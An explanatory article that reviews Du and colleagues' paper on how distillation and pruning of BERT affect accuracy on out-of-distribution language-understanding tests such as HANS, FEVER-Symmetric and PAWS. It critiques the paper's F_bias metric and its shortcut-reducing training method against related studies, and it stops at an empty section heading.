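# Mengnan Du's "Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding"

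## What did the paper set out to test, and why?

*Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* is a 2023 paper in natural language processing by Mengnan Du, Subhabrata Mukherjee, Yu Cheng, Milad Shokouhi, Xia Hu and Ahmed Hassan Awadallah. It is about model compression, which reduces a trained model's size or the computation it needs while trying to preserve its accuracy. The authors wanted to know whether compressed versions of the language model BERT, which do nearly as well as the original on familiar data, also do so on unfamiliar data, and found that they do not. When they removed 40% of the weights in BERT's layers, for instance, accuracy on one task fell by 0.2 percentage points on familiar examples and by 5.1 points on unfamiliar ones. The authors attribute the difference to shortcuts, superficial clues that happen to predict the right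 answer in the training data, and propose a way to train compressed models to rely on them less.

### BERT and the three tasks

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT-base, the version that Du and colleagues compressed, has 12 layers and about 110 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Google first trained it on a large body of ordinary text, mostly by hiding words and having the model predict them. This teaches the model a lot about language but not how to do a particular task, so developers then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of that task. Du and colleagues chose three tasks that each involve comparing two pieces of text.

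In natural language inference, the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge" (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019, *Right for the Wrong Reasons*). The training data is MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 such pairs.

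In fact verification, a model labels a claim according to whether a passage of evidence supports it, refutes it or gives too little information. The dataset for this task is FEVER. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses as an example a FEVER claim that a man named Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life. The evidence puts him in a street gang with roots in Los Angeles, so the right label is "refutes".

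Quora Question Pairs (QQP) contains about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, and the task is to identify which pairs are duplicates. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) shows that wording can differ while meaning stays the same, using the example of "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights to Florida from NYC".

### Two ways to shrink a model

Knowledge distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". For each training example, the teacher outputs a probability for every label, and the student learns to reproduce those probabilities. The probabilities carry more information than the label alone. For example, 60% on entailment and 35% on neutral shows that the example was a close call for the teacher. Some methods also train the student to copy the teacher's internal states. The best-known student of BERT has 40% fewer parameters than BERT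 and runs 60% faster, according to *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (2019).

Pruning removes parts of the full model. Magnitude pruning sets the individual weights closest to zero to zero, on the assumption that they matter least. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, so at 60% sparsity 40% of the weights remain. Structured pruning removes whole components, here attention heads, which are the units within each layer that determine which other words are relevant to a given word. Zeroing scattered weights mainly saves storage, while removing heads also saves some computation. When Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) cut 45% of BERT's heads in *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, the model ran only 1.2 times as fast.

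The demand for compressed models comes largely from phones and other devices with little memory and battery power. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) note that compressed models need less of both and respond faster. They think many of the algorithms on an ordinary phone have probably been compressed in some way. The DistilBERT team built a question-answering app and timed it on an iPhone 7 Plus. Excluding the step that splits text into word pieces, their model was 71% faster than BERT, and it took up 207 megabytes. Developers have usually judged such models by how much accuracy they keep on a standard test set, a measure that Du and colleagues distrusted.

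### Shortcuts, and why ordinary test data hides them

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without bearing on the task itself. In the earlier example of the judge and the actor, a model could label the pair correctly by working out who paid whom, or just by answering "entailment" whenever every important word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the words are the same, so the word-checking model still answers "entailment", which is now wrong.

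Training on MNLI does little to make a model learn the harder method. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples in which the word-overlap rule gives the right answer and only 261 in which it fails. Even among those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model can keep the rule and get these right by also learning to treat that mismatch as a sign of contradiction.

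Many shortcuts come from how people make the datasets. For MNLI, crowd workers received a sentence and wrote one new sentence that it entailed, one that it contradicted and one that it left open. Workers in a hurry fall into habits, such as using negation to write a contradiction quickly. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the sentences workers wrote, called hypotheses. It picked the right label about 53% of the time, while guessing among the three labels would be right about a third of the time. FEVER has the same problem. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on claims without the evidence needed to check them, and it reached 61.7% against a baseline of 33.3%.

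Researchers normally test a model on a "development set", examples held back from training but drawn from the same source. This in-distribution data contains the same clues as the training data. In FEVER's training set, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in claims go with the label "refutes", and in the development set 90% do. A model that reacts to "did not" and ignores the evidence is therefore often marked correct in testing. A compressed model could lose some of its grasp of sentence structure, rely more on the clues to compensate, and show almost no change in its score.

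### Test sets that defeat the shortcuts

Detecting this requires out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which differs from the training data. Du and colleagues used existing OOD sets designed so that a known shortcut stops working.

HANS, the inference set by McCoy and colleagues, targets the word-overlap shortcut and two narrower versions of it. One is the assumption that a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its own words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". The other is the assumption that a premise entails any complete clause inside it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept". For each of the three shortcuts, they wrote five sentence templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it fails, then filled each template 1,000 times, for a total of 30,000 examples. They chose nouns and verbs that go together plausibly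 in any order, so that a model could not rely on common sense about who does what. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and chance accuracy is 50%.

BERT, which scored about 84% on MNLI's own test data, labelled nearly all the HANS examples "entailment". It got 0% on sentences that only swap subject and object. People also find HANS harder than MNLI, with online workers averaging 76% and linguists 97%. But the workers did about equally well on both labels, whereas someone using the shortcut would do much worse on "non-entailment" examples. After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar examples to BERT's training data, it did very well on HANS, so its earlier failure was largely due to the MNLI training data.

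Schuster and colleagues built FEVER-Symmetric so that a model can't predict the label from the claim alone. For each claim and its evidence, they wrote a second claim and passage that stand in the same relation but state contrary facts. In the new claim about Stanley Williams, he moved from Cuba to California at 15, and in the new evidence, he was born in Havana and never left the country. Here each passage refutes its own claim and supports the other one. Combining both claims with both passages gives four pairs, in which each claim and each passage appears once with "supports" and once with "refutes", so no phrase in either one alone can predict the label better than chance. The full set has 956 pairs, built from 239 originals. BERT scored 86.2% on the ordinary development data and 58.3% on the newly written pairs.

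For duplicate questions the shortcut is again word overlap. QQP has only about 1,000 pairs made up of exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues built PAWS to supply more pairs with high word overlap, both paraphrases and non-paraphrases. A program swapped words of the same type within a sentence and kept the results that a language model rated as natural, which turned "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" Swapping mostly changes the meaning, so to get more paraphrases the researchers also translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, which tends to reorder the words but keep the meaning. Five people judged each pair. BERT, fine-tuned on QQP, scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on the part of PAWS made from Quora questions. Labeling every pair a duplicate would have scored about the same, since 31.3% of that part are paraphrases.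 Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's score to 85%. Du and colleagues tested on both the Quora and the Wikipedia parts.

The full-sized BERT therefore also does poorly on all three sets. Du and colleagues had to find out whether compressed models do even worse.

### What was known in 2021

Work on images gave good reason to suspect so. Hooker and colleagues trained 30 image classifiers at each of several levels of sparsity and compared them with 30 unpruned ones. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, removing half the weights lowered average accuracy from 76.68% to 75.87%, and removing 90% lowered it to 72.60%. The damage was uneven. At 90% sparsity, accuracy on 637 classes shifted by significantly more or less than the average, and on about 10% of the test images the pruned models' most common answer differed from the unpruned models'.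 Many of those images are also hard for people to label, because they show several objects or call for a fine distinction. Pruned models also coped worse with distorted pictures. Under one kind of visual noise, models at 90% sparsity were 40% less accurate than unpruned models on the same pictures. Quantization, which keeps every weight but stores it with fewer digits, did less harm. Hooker and colleagues named language as an area for similar tests.

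Two groups published related work on language models in September 2021, a month before Du's first version. Xu and colleagues compressed BERT in several ways, fine-tuned it on MNLI and subjected it to an adversarial attack. The attack, a program named TextFooler, replaces words until the model's answer changes, so its examples are tailored to each model, whereas HANS is a fixed list. Under attack, the original BERT had 8.1% accuracy, three distilled models had between 5.9% and 6.7%, and a model with pruned heads had 9.1%. A model quantized after training had 40.2%, but it lost this advantage when the researchers fine-tuned it again. So compression did not always make the model more vulnerable to this attack. A model might also resist word substitution but still rely on shortcuts, or the reverse.

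The second study, *How to Select One Among All?* (Li, Rashid and colleagues, 2021), came much closer. It also ran adversarial attacks, but it tested distilled models on HANS and the Quora part of PAWS as well. The teacher was RoBERTa-large, a bigger and more thoroughly trained relative of BERT. It scored 6.4 points higher than the small model DistilRoBERTa on MNLI's development set (90.2% to 83.8%) and 19.6 points higher on HANS (78.2% to 58.6%). For duplicate questions, its lead grew from 0.3 points on QQP to 8.5 on PAWS. Better distillation methods narrowed the gap on HANS without closing it. Du and colleagues would report essentially the same result for distillation, on two of the same test sets. But Li and colleagues were mainly comparing distillation methods and did not test pruning. Du and colleagues tested both distillation and pruning, added fact verification, and tried to find out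 why robustness fell.

### From preprint to conference paper

The project grew out of Du's internship at Microsoft Research in the summer of 2021. Du also published a study of shortcut learning in language models that year. The paper first appeared as a preprint in October 2021 under the title *What do Compressed Large Language Models Forget?*, which echoes the title of a paper by Hooker and colleagues. A revision with the present title followed in February 2023, and the paper appeared that May in Dubrovnik at the conference of the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (EACL).

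The main result tables are the same in both versions, but the claims around them became more modest. The first abstract stated that there had been "no study" of how compression affects the robustness of models like BERT. The later one changed this to "very few", a correction made necessary by the work of Xu and colleagues and Li and colleagues, though the final paper cites only the former. "Adversarial" test sets were also renamed "out-of-distribution", which better describes fixed collections like HANS, although the conclusion still uses "adversarial".

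The third change is to the claim about the proposed remedy. The authors first wrote that it improves accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data, but in 2023 they wrote only that it does not sacrifice accuracy on familiar data. Their results fit the second wording better. Compared with plain fine-tuning, the remedy raised development-set accuracy on all three tasks for a distilled model. For a model pruned to 40% sparsity, it raised accuracy only on MNLI and lowered it by 0.3 points on FEVER and 0.1 on QQP. Microsoft Research's website lists the paper under EACL with the old title and the old abstract, which contains the stronger claims.

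## Do compressed models lose more accuracy on unfamiliar data?

In Du and colleagues' experiments, every compressed model lost a larger share of its accuracy on unfamiliar data than BERT-base did. The loss was from 0.6% to 31% larger, depending on the model and the task. Other researchers' results mostly agree for distilled models, but several suggest the opposite for moderately pruned models.

### The models and their training

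The distilled models were DistilBERT and MiniLM, each with 66 million parameters. MiniLM was trained to copy its teacher's attention patterns. Developers distilled both models from BERT on general text, before any particular task, so Du and colleagues could fine-tune them on labelled examples just like BERT-base. They left out TinyBERT, whose developers fine-tuned it with extra generated data, and MobileBERT, which had a larger teacher. For comparison, they added two models of the same size that had no teacher, one made of BERT's first six layers and the other a six-layer model pretrained from scratch.

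For weight pruning, Du and colleagues removed the smallest weights step by step during fine-tuning until 20%, 40%, 60% or 70% were gone. They pruned only BERT's 12 layers, not the embeddings, which turn words into numbers. At 40% sparsity they list 65.4 million parameters, which is 60% of the whole model's 109 million. But the layers hold only about 84 million of those, so removing 40% of the layers' weights should have left about 75 million parameters in the model. The pruned model was therefore somewhat larger than the distilled models it appears to match in size.

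For head pruning, Du and colleagues estimated how much switching off each of the model's 144 attention heads would change its error, then removed the 28 with the least effect. Removing more than 28 lowered accuracy on familiar data. They made three models this way and reported their results only on MNLI.

Du and colleagues trained all models for five epochs, or passes through the training data, at a learning rate of 2e-5. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Each score is an average over three runs, and they don't report how much the runs differed.

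### How they measured the loss

A compressed model usually does a little worse on everything, so a lower score on HANS doesn't by itself mean that the model relies more on shortcuts. To allow for this, Du and colleagues first calculated the share of its accuracy that each model loses between the development set and the OOD data:

Δ = (development accuracy − OOD accuracy) / development accuracy

They then divided the compressed model's loss by BERT-base's to get a number they call relative bias:

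F_bias = Δ(compressed model) / Δ(BERT-base)

An F_bias above 1 means that the compressed model loses proportionally more accuracy than BERT-base. For example, BERT-base scored 84.2% on MNLI and 59.8% on HANS, a proportional loss of 0.290. The model with 40% of its weights removed scored 84.0% and 54.7%, a loss of 0.349. Dividing 0.349 by 0.290 gives an F_bias of 1.204, so the pruned model's loss was about 20% larger.

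| Model | MNLI accuracy (%) | HANS accuracy (%) | F_bias, MNLI | F_bias, FEVER | F_bias, QQP | Average F_bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.2 | 59.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% of weights removed | 84.4 | 55.5 | 1.182 | 1.045 | 1.037 | 1.088 |
| 40% removed | 84.0 | 54.7 | 1.204 | 1.051 | 1.049 | 1.101 |
| 60% removed | 83.4 | 52.8 | 1.266 | 1.068 | 1.061 | 1.132 |
| 70% removed | 81.8 | 52.2 | 1.249 | 1.063 | 1.065 | 1.127 |
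| DistilBERT | 82.3 | 51.2 | 1.289 | 1.183 | 1.006 | 1.159 |
| MiniLM | 83.1 | 51.4 | 1.309 | 1.137 | 1.039 | 1.162 |
| BERT's first six layers | 80.8 | 51.6 | 1.247 | 1.163 | 1.056 | 1.155 |
| Six layers, pretrained from scratch | 81.6 | 52.2 | 1.229 | 1.115 | 1.045 | 1.130 |
| 28 heads removed (three models) | 84.0–84.2 | 53.7–55.5 | 1.172–1.250 | – | – | – |

The effect is clearest on MNLI. Removing 28 heads cost at most 0.2 points on the development set and between 4.3 and 6.1 points on HANS. Du and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which light head pruning slightly improved accuracy on familiar data. At 70% sparsity the model lost 2.4 points on MNLI and 7.6 on HANS. (The paper's text gives the first figure as 1.9, which is DistilBERT's loss.)

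Pruning did less damage on the other tasks. With 60% of its weights removed, the model still matched BERT-base on FEVER's development set, but it lost 2.0 points on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric and 1.2 on the second. DistilBERT's result on QQP is the table's weakest evidence that compressed models lose more accuracy on unfamiliar data. DistilBERT lost 1.0 point on the development set, 0.8 on the Wikipedia part of PAWS and 0.1 on the Quora part. Its F_bias is above 1 only because the PAWS scores were already so low that a smaller drop is a larger proportion of them.

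### Problems with F_bias

F_bias can improve when a model gets worse. Between 60% and 70% sparsity, accuracy on HANS fell from 52.8% to 52.2%, but F_bias also fell, from 1.266 to 1.249, as if the model had become more robust. Accuracy on HANS had little room to fall because it was already close to 50%, the score of a model that always answers "entailment". Accuracy on MNLI had more room and dropped by 1.6 points, which narrowed the gap between the two accuracies. A model that guessed at random would score about 33% on MNLI and 50% on HANS, and its F_bias would be negative.

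PAWS has a similar floor, the score a model gets by calling every pair a duplicate. It is 28.2% on the Quora test pairs and 44.2% on the Wikipedia ones, based on the label counts in *A Win-win Deal* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2022). BERT-base got 34.7% and 48.9%, so compressed models could lose only a few points before reaching the floor. Du and colleagues also pooled the two parts, and since the Wikipedia part has 8,000 pairs and the Quora part 677, the pooled result almost entirely reflects performance on Wikipedia sentences.

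These floors limit how high F_bias can go. If a model kept all of BERT-base's accuracy on familiar data but relied completely on word overlap, its F_bias would be about 1.40 on MNLI and only 1.11 on QQP. The averages in the last column of the table therefore combine numbers on different scales, and some of the low values for QQP correspond to large losses. At 70% sparsity, the model lost about three quarters of BERT-base's small lead over the "always duplicate" score, though its F_bias was just 1.065. DistilBERT lost about 15% of that lead, so it held up well on this task.

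Accuracy on PAWS can also rise without the model getting better at the task. A model that labeled every pair in the Quora part "not duplicate" would score 71.8%, twice what BERT-base scored. To reduce this problem, Liu and colleagues replaced accuracy with F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Some of their most heavily pruned models still improved on PAWS just as their performance on QQP collapsed. They advise counting a gain on OOD data only if performance on familiar data holds up.

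Another way to measure robustness is to compare each model with a general trend. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* that when researchers plot many models, OOD accuracy usually rises in a straight line with accuracy on familiar data. A model above the line has "effective robustness", while one below it is fragile even for its level of accuracy. This comparison would help distinguish compressed models that rely more on shortcuts from ones that are just weaker overall, but drawing the line takes many uncompressed models. Du and colleagues tested only two, BERT-base and the six-layer model pretrained from scratch.

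### Variation between training runs

Random differences in training have a large effect on HANS scores. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. Accuracy on MNLI was always between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS sentences that swap subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%.

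Overall HANS scores are steadier because they average over many sentence types. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) report that BERT-base averaged 62.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, compared with 0.2 on MNLI. They attribute the larger variation to the similarity of the HANS examples. A model tends to get sentences from the same template right or wrong together, so a small change in the model can flip many answers at once, and the score is less precise than one would expect from 30,000 examples.

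If Du's runs varied about as much, two three-run averages would typically differ by a little over a point by chance. The losses on HANS, between 4.3 and 8.6 points, are much too large to be due to chance alone, but some of the other losses could be. Each version of FEVER-Symmetric has about 712 examples, so the 40%-pruned model's 0.5-point loss on the second version is about four examples. DistilBERT's loss on the Quora part of PAWS is less than one example.

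### Is compression to blame, or just small size?

A small model might do badly on HANS simply because it is small. Du and colleagues argue that size isn't the whole explanation, because the distilled models have a higher average F_bias (1.159 and 1.162) than the six-layer model pretrained from scratch (1.130). But the model pretrained from scratch, which was not distilled, still shows about four fifths of the distilled models' excess over BERT-base. BERT's first six layers, also used without distillation, average 1.155, nearly the same as DistilBERT's average.

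The remaining difference also varies between datasets. On HANS, the distilled models scored 0.8 and 1.0 points below the pretrained one, which could be due to chance. On FEVER-Symmetric, they scored 1.3 to 2.8 points lower, but they also scored lower on FEVER's ordinary development set. On QQP, DistilBERT had a lower F_bias than the pretrained model.

The MNLI results support the narrower claim that distillation recovered some of the accuracy a small model loses on familiar data but did not make it more robust. Compared with the pretrained model, DistilBERT gained 0.7 points on the development set and MiniLM gained 1.5, but neither gained anything on HANS. Someone choosing between small models by their development scores would pick MiniLM and get no benefit on HANS.

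Du and colleagues' second argument is that the three models with 28 heads removed are the same size but differ in accuracy on HANS, scoring 55.5%, 55.3% and 53.7%. Du and colleagues don't explain how the three models differ, and retraining a single model could easily produce a spread like this.

Model size probably explains much of the loss on HANS, but that may not be true of every test. Zhou and colleagues found that BERT-large scored 1.9 points higher than BERT-base on MNLI and 10.1 points higher on HANS. Du's results show the same pattern of a small change on familiar data and a large one on HANS, but the difference between BERT-base and BERT-large involves no compression. For other kinds of unfamiliar data, *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020) reports that larger BERT models did not have a smaller gap between familiar and unfamiliar data, while DistilBERT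 was sometimes less robust than BERT.

### The same models in Du's other papers

Du also co-wrote *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (Du, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2021) and *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2023), which include some of the same tests. Both papers propose remedies for shortcuts but also report scores for ordinary models without a remedy. In the table, Sym1 and Sym2 are the two versions of FEVER-Symmetric.

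| Study | Model | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Sym1 | Sym2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, 2021 (shortcuts) | BERT-base | 84.20 | 52.17 | 85.10 | 54.01 | 62.40 |
| | DistilBERT | 82.37 | 53.83 | 85.57 | 54.95 | 62.35 |
| Du and colleagues, 2023 (compression) | BERT-base | 84.2 | 59.8 | 86.2 | 58.9 | 64.5 |
| | DistilBERT | 82.3 | 51.2 | 84.5 | 51.9 | 60.4 |
| He and colleagues, 2023 | BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.4 | 85.6 | 55.1 | 62.2 |

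In the 2021 study, DistilBERT did slightly better than BERT-base on HANS and Sym1 and equally well on Sym2. Its F_bias would have been about 0.91 on MNLI and just under 1 on FEVER, so DistilBERT was more robust by this measure. But BERT-base did better on the "hard" part of MNLI's development set, which contains the examples that a model shown only the hypothesis gets wrong. BERT-base scored 75.4% to DistilBERT's 73.0%, a slightly wider lead than on the full set.

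The two studies trained their models differently. In 2021 the team put a larger classifier on top of BERT, which included a recurrent network (which reads words in sequence), and trained for six epochs. They thought this classifier probably made the models rely more on shortcuts. That could explain part of the reversal on HANS, because BERT-base scored only 52.2% before compression and so had almost no robustness to lose.

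BERT-base's MNLI scores in the three papers are within 0.3 points of each other, but its HANS scores are 52.2%, 59.8% and 62.4%. Differences in training don't obviously explain all such gaps. On FEVER, He and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of epochs as the compression paper, but their BERT-base scored 3.8 points lower on Sym1. No pruned model in the compression paper lost that much on Sym1, though the distilled models lost 7.0 and 5.5 points.

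Du and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They note that the learning rate and the number of epochs can strongly affect robustness, and that longer training can help on OOD data. So they trained all their models the same way and drew conclusions only about how compressed models compare with BERT-base. This is a good answer to the complaint that their BERT-base scores differ from other people's, but it doesn't show that the comparison would be the same with another training setup. The 2021 study also trained both models the same way, and DistilBERT did better on HANS.

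### Pruned models that stayed robust

Liu and colleagues cite the first version of Du's paper but reach a different conclusion about pruning. They pruned BERT on the same three tasks and averaged four runs. One of their methods, like Du's, removed the smallest weights in steps. The other, mask training, kept the weights at their original values and learned which ones to keep. Up to 70% sparsity, the pruned models retained at least 95% of BERT's performance on familiar data. With ordinary training, both methods produced models that did slightly better than full BERT on HANS and PAWS. Liu and colleagues suggest that pruning may remove some of the weights that encode shortcuts.

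Training time may explain some of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the full BERT on MNLI for three epochs and then pruned it over five more, so their pruned models had more training than the full model they outperformed. Du and colleagues gave every model five epochs, which is more even, but their pruned models had to learn the task and recover from losing weights in the time BERT-base had for learning alone. Neither experiment separates the effects of pruning and training time.

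Liu and colleagues also tested how robust a pruned model could be in principle. They took a BERT model fine-tuned only on MNLI and used mask training to choose which weights to keep, this time with HANS-style examples in the training data. With 20% to 70% of the weights removed, the remaining network scored nearly 100% on HANS. BERT therefore already had the weights it needed to solve HANS, and removing others could make it do so. This result shows what pruning can achieve, not what it normally does, because a developer who doesn't know which shortcuts to expect wouldn't have such examples to train on.

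A more practical version of the method used no HANS examples and instead reduced the influence of training examples that a simple shortcut-based model could solve. Applied to RoBERTa-base, it removed half the weights, raised accuracy on HANS from 68.3% to 75.2%, and lowered accuracy on MNLI by 1.7 points. The full RoBERTa-base reached 76.2% on HANS when trained with the same adjustment, so most of the gain came from the training, and pruning did little harm.

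Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto (2024) separate distillation from pruning more directly in *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?* They compressed BERT in 18 ways and averaged five runs of each. They divided MNLI into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation word such as "no" or "never", and recorded each model's accuracy on its worst group. A model that uses negation as a shortcut for predicting contradiction will do badly on the rare examples where negation appears with another label. Only 1,521 of about 206,000 training examples combine negation with entailment. Unlike HANS, the test examples come from the same source as the training data, but the shortcut fails on the rare ones in the same way.

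DistilBERT's worst-group accuracy was 58.4%, 5.7 points below BERT-base's 64.1%, while its average accuracy was only 2.4 points lower. This agrees with Du's result for distillation, as do earlier experiments by Li and colleagues. Removing 20% of the attention heads also lowered worst-group accuracy, to 61.2%. But removing individual weights raised it to 66.2% at 20% sparsity and 67.3% at 40%, whereas Du's models lost 4.3 and 5.1 points on HANS at those levels. Worst-group accuracy fell to 63.1% at 60% sparsity, about a point below BERT-base, and to 40.3% at 80%, where average accuracy was still 74.3%.

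## Why do shortcuts get the blame, and how does the proposed remedy work?

Du and colleagues blame shortcuts because pruned models lose the most accuracy on examples with no obvious clue to the label. Their remedy, Robust Model Compression (RMC), trains a compressed model to be less confident about examples that probably contain a shortcut. RMC raised accuracy on every out-of-distribution (OOD) set, but the experiments do not show how much of the gain comes from picking out the right examples.

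### Easy and hard examples

The diagnosis uses only MNLI. Gururangan and colleagues had divided its examples by whether their classifier, which saw only the hypothesis, labelled them correctly. The development set has 5,488 "easy" examples that the classifier got right and 4,302 "hard" ones that it got wrong. Du and colleagues tested pruned models on both groups at five levels of sparsity, from 20% to 85%. At 40% sparsity, the model scored 91.0% on the easy examples and 74.9% on the hard ones, a gap of 16.1 points. At 85%, the gap was 22.7 points. Du and colleagues conclude that compressed models overfit to the easy examples. They also report that these models are overconfident on easy examples, but give no figures for this.

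The widening gap is weaker evidence than it looks. The 85% sparsity level is above the 70% limit that Du and colleagues set for their main experiments because training becomes unstable beyond it. Removing 40% of the weights lowered the HANS score by 5.1 points but seems to have barely changed the easy–hard gap from that of an uncompressed model. In the 2021 study of shortcuts by Du and colleagues, uncompressed BERT-base scored 84.2% on the whole development set and 75.4% on the hard part, which implies about 91.1% on the easy part and a gap of 15.7 points. The comparison is rough because that model had a different classifier on top.

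One likely reason is that the two tests involve different shortcuts. A classifier given only the hypothesis can use words like "never", but it can't detect that the hypothesis repeats the premise's words, which is the shortcut HANS tests for.

Weaker uncompressed models also have wider gaps. Gururangan and colleagues tested three older inference models on MNLI. The gap was 29.5 points for the model with 72.0% overall accuracy, 26.9 for the one with 74.1%, and 23.5 for the one with 77.0%. Heavy pruning may therefore widen the gap just by making a model less accurate. Ruling this out would require comparing a pruned model with an uncompressed one of the same overall accuracy.

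A correct answer on an easy example also doesn't mean that a model used a shortcut. The hypothesis-only classifier would get a third of the examples right by guessing, so some easy examples contain no useful clue. In others, the clue is part of the task. Gururangan and colleagues point out that "animal" is common in entailed hypotheses partly because a dog is an animal. A more direct test would examine which words a compressed model relies on. Du had a technique for this in 2021 but didn't apply it to the compressed models.

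In the more recent *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) studied where pruning does damage. They pruned BERT with eight methods, trained 30 models for each setting, and collected the test examples on which the pruned models' most common answer differed from the unpruned models'. On SNLI, an inference dataset similar to MNLI, the method closest to Du's changed the answer on 3% of examples at 20% sparsity and 12% at 70%. Across four datasets, the affected examples tended to be longer and more complex, with more difficult words. Tropeano and colleagues didn't test for shortcuts. Both accounts could be true, since a model that can no longer follow a complicated sentence may fall back on a shortcut, but their results also fit the simpler explanation that pruned models are worse at complicated text.

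### How RMC works

RMC is a form of knowledge distillation in which the teacher's probabilities are less extreme for some examples than for others. It first scores the training examples, then trains the compressed model.

To score the examples, Du and colleagues prune BERT-base to five levels of sparsity between 20% and 85% and record each pruned model's loss on every training example. The loss is a measure of error that grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. They then calculate the variance v of the five losses. If the loss hardly changes as the model shrinks, they take the example to be easy and likely to contain a shortcut. If it changes a lot, they take the example to be hard. They convert the variance into a difficulty degree d:

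d = α + (1 − α) × (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min)

Here v_min and v_max are the smallest and largest variances in the training set. The example with the largest variance gets d = 1, and the one with the smallest gets d = α.

In the second stage, they fine-tune an ordinary BERT-base as the teacher and smooth its probabilities. They raise each probability to the power d, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

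smoothed p_j = p_j^d / (p_1^d + p_2^d + … + p_K^d)

K is the number of labels. Suppose the teacher gives three labels probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. With d = 1, these probabilities stay the same. With d = 0.5, the formula takes their square roots, which are about 0.975, 0.2 and 0.1, and dividing by their sum gives 0.76, 0.16 and 0.08. With d = 0.3, the top label's probability falls to 0.61, but the order of the labels never changes.

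The compressed model then learns from both the smoothed probabilities and the true label:

loss = (1 − λ) × (error on the true label) + λ × (difference from the smoothed probabilities)

Du and colleagues set λ to 0.9, so the teacher has nine times the weight of the label. In the example with d = 0.5, if the top label is correct, the compressed model minimizes the loss by giving it a probability of about 0.79. A higher probability increases the loss, so training doesn't reward an ever stronger link between a clue like "never" and the label "contradiction". MiniLM trains on this loss during fine-tuning, and a pruned model trains on it while its weights are being removed.

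The floor α prevents the smoothing from erasing the teacher's answer. Du and colleagues use 0.5 for MNLI, 0.3 for FEVER and 0.2 for QQP, with lower values for datasets they consider more biased. They chose these values without the OOD sets, by splitting the development data into low-variance and high-variance examples and comparing accuracy on the two groups. The low value for QQP fits a finding in *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) that a simple model using only word overlap could solve almost 80% of QQP's training examples. The model gave the correct label more than 80% probability in 53% of QQP examples but only 12% of MNLI examples.

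### Does variance identify shortcuts?

Du and colleagues checked the score on MNLI's development set by labeling low-variance examples easy and the rest hard. These labels matched the split by Gururangan and colleagues for 82.8% of examples, while labeling every example easy would match 56%. The variance is therefore informative, but RMC uses it on training examples, where the pruned models' losses could follow a different pattern because the models have already learned from those examples. The check also doesn't cover word overlap, because the split comes from a classifier given only the hypotheses.

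Low variance can also mean that every pruned model gets an example wrong by about the same amount. RMC would count such an example as easy and smooth it strongly, the opposite of what its designers want for hard examples. Du and colleagues cite *Active Bias* (Chang, Learned-Miller and McCallum, 2017) for the idea that high variance marks hard examples. But Chang and colleagues used variance to find examples that a model gets right at some points in training and wrong at others. They treated examples that it always gets wrong as a separate group that may be too difficult or mislabelled.

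In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) measured how much the probability of the correct label varied during training for each example in MNLI and three other datasets. The model always got most of the low-variance examples right, but it almost always got a smaller group wrong, often because they were mislabelled. Strong smoothing may do little harm when an example is mislabelled, but it reduces what the compressed model can learn from one that is correctly labelled but difficult.

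RMC reduces this problem somewhat by using losses. When the probability of the correct label drops from 0.99 to 0.90, the loss rises by only 0.1, but when it drops from 0.10 to 0.01, the loss rises by 2.3. An example that all five models get wrong can therefore still have high variance if the models' confidence differs.

Results from Swayamdipta and colleagues also give some support to the idea behind RMC, because examples with high variation seem to improve a model's performance on unfamiliar data more than other examples do. A RoBERTa-large model trained on only the third of MNLI with the most variation scored 66.9% on a separate diagnostic test, compared with 65.0% for a model trained on all the data and 64.6% for one trained on a random third.

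However, RMC may smooth nearly the whole dataset heavily and leave only a few examples alone. In Du and colleagues' results, the vast majority of examples had low variation. If variance across pruned models has a similar distribution, most values of d will be close to α, because the formula compares every example with the single largest variance. On MNLI, an example with a tenth of the largest variance would get a d of about 0.55. The paper doesn't report the distribution of d.

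### Earlier versions of the method

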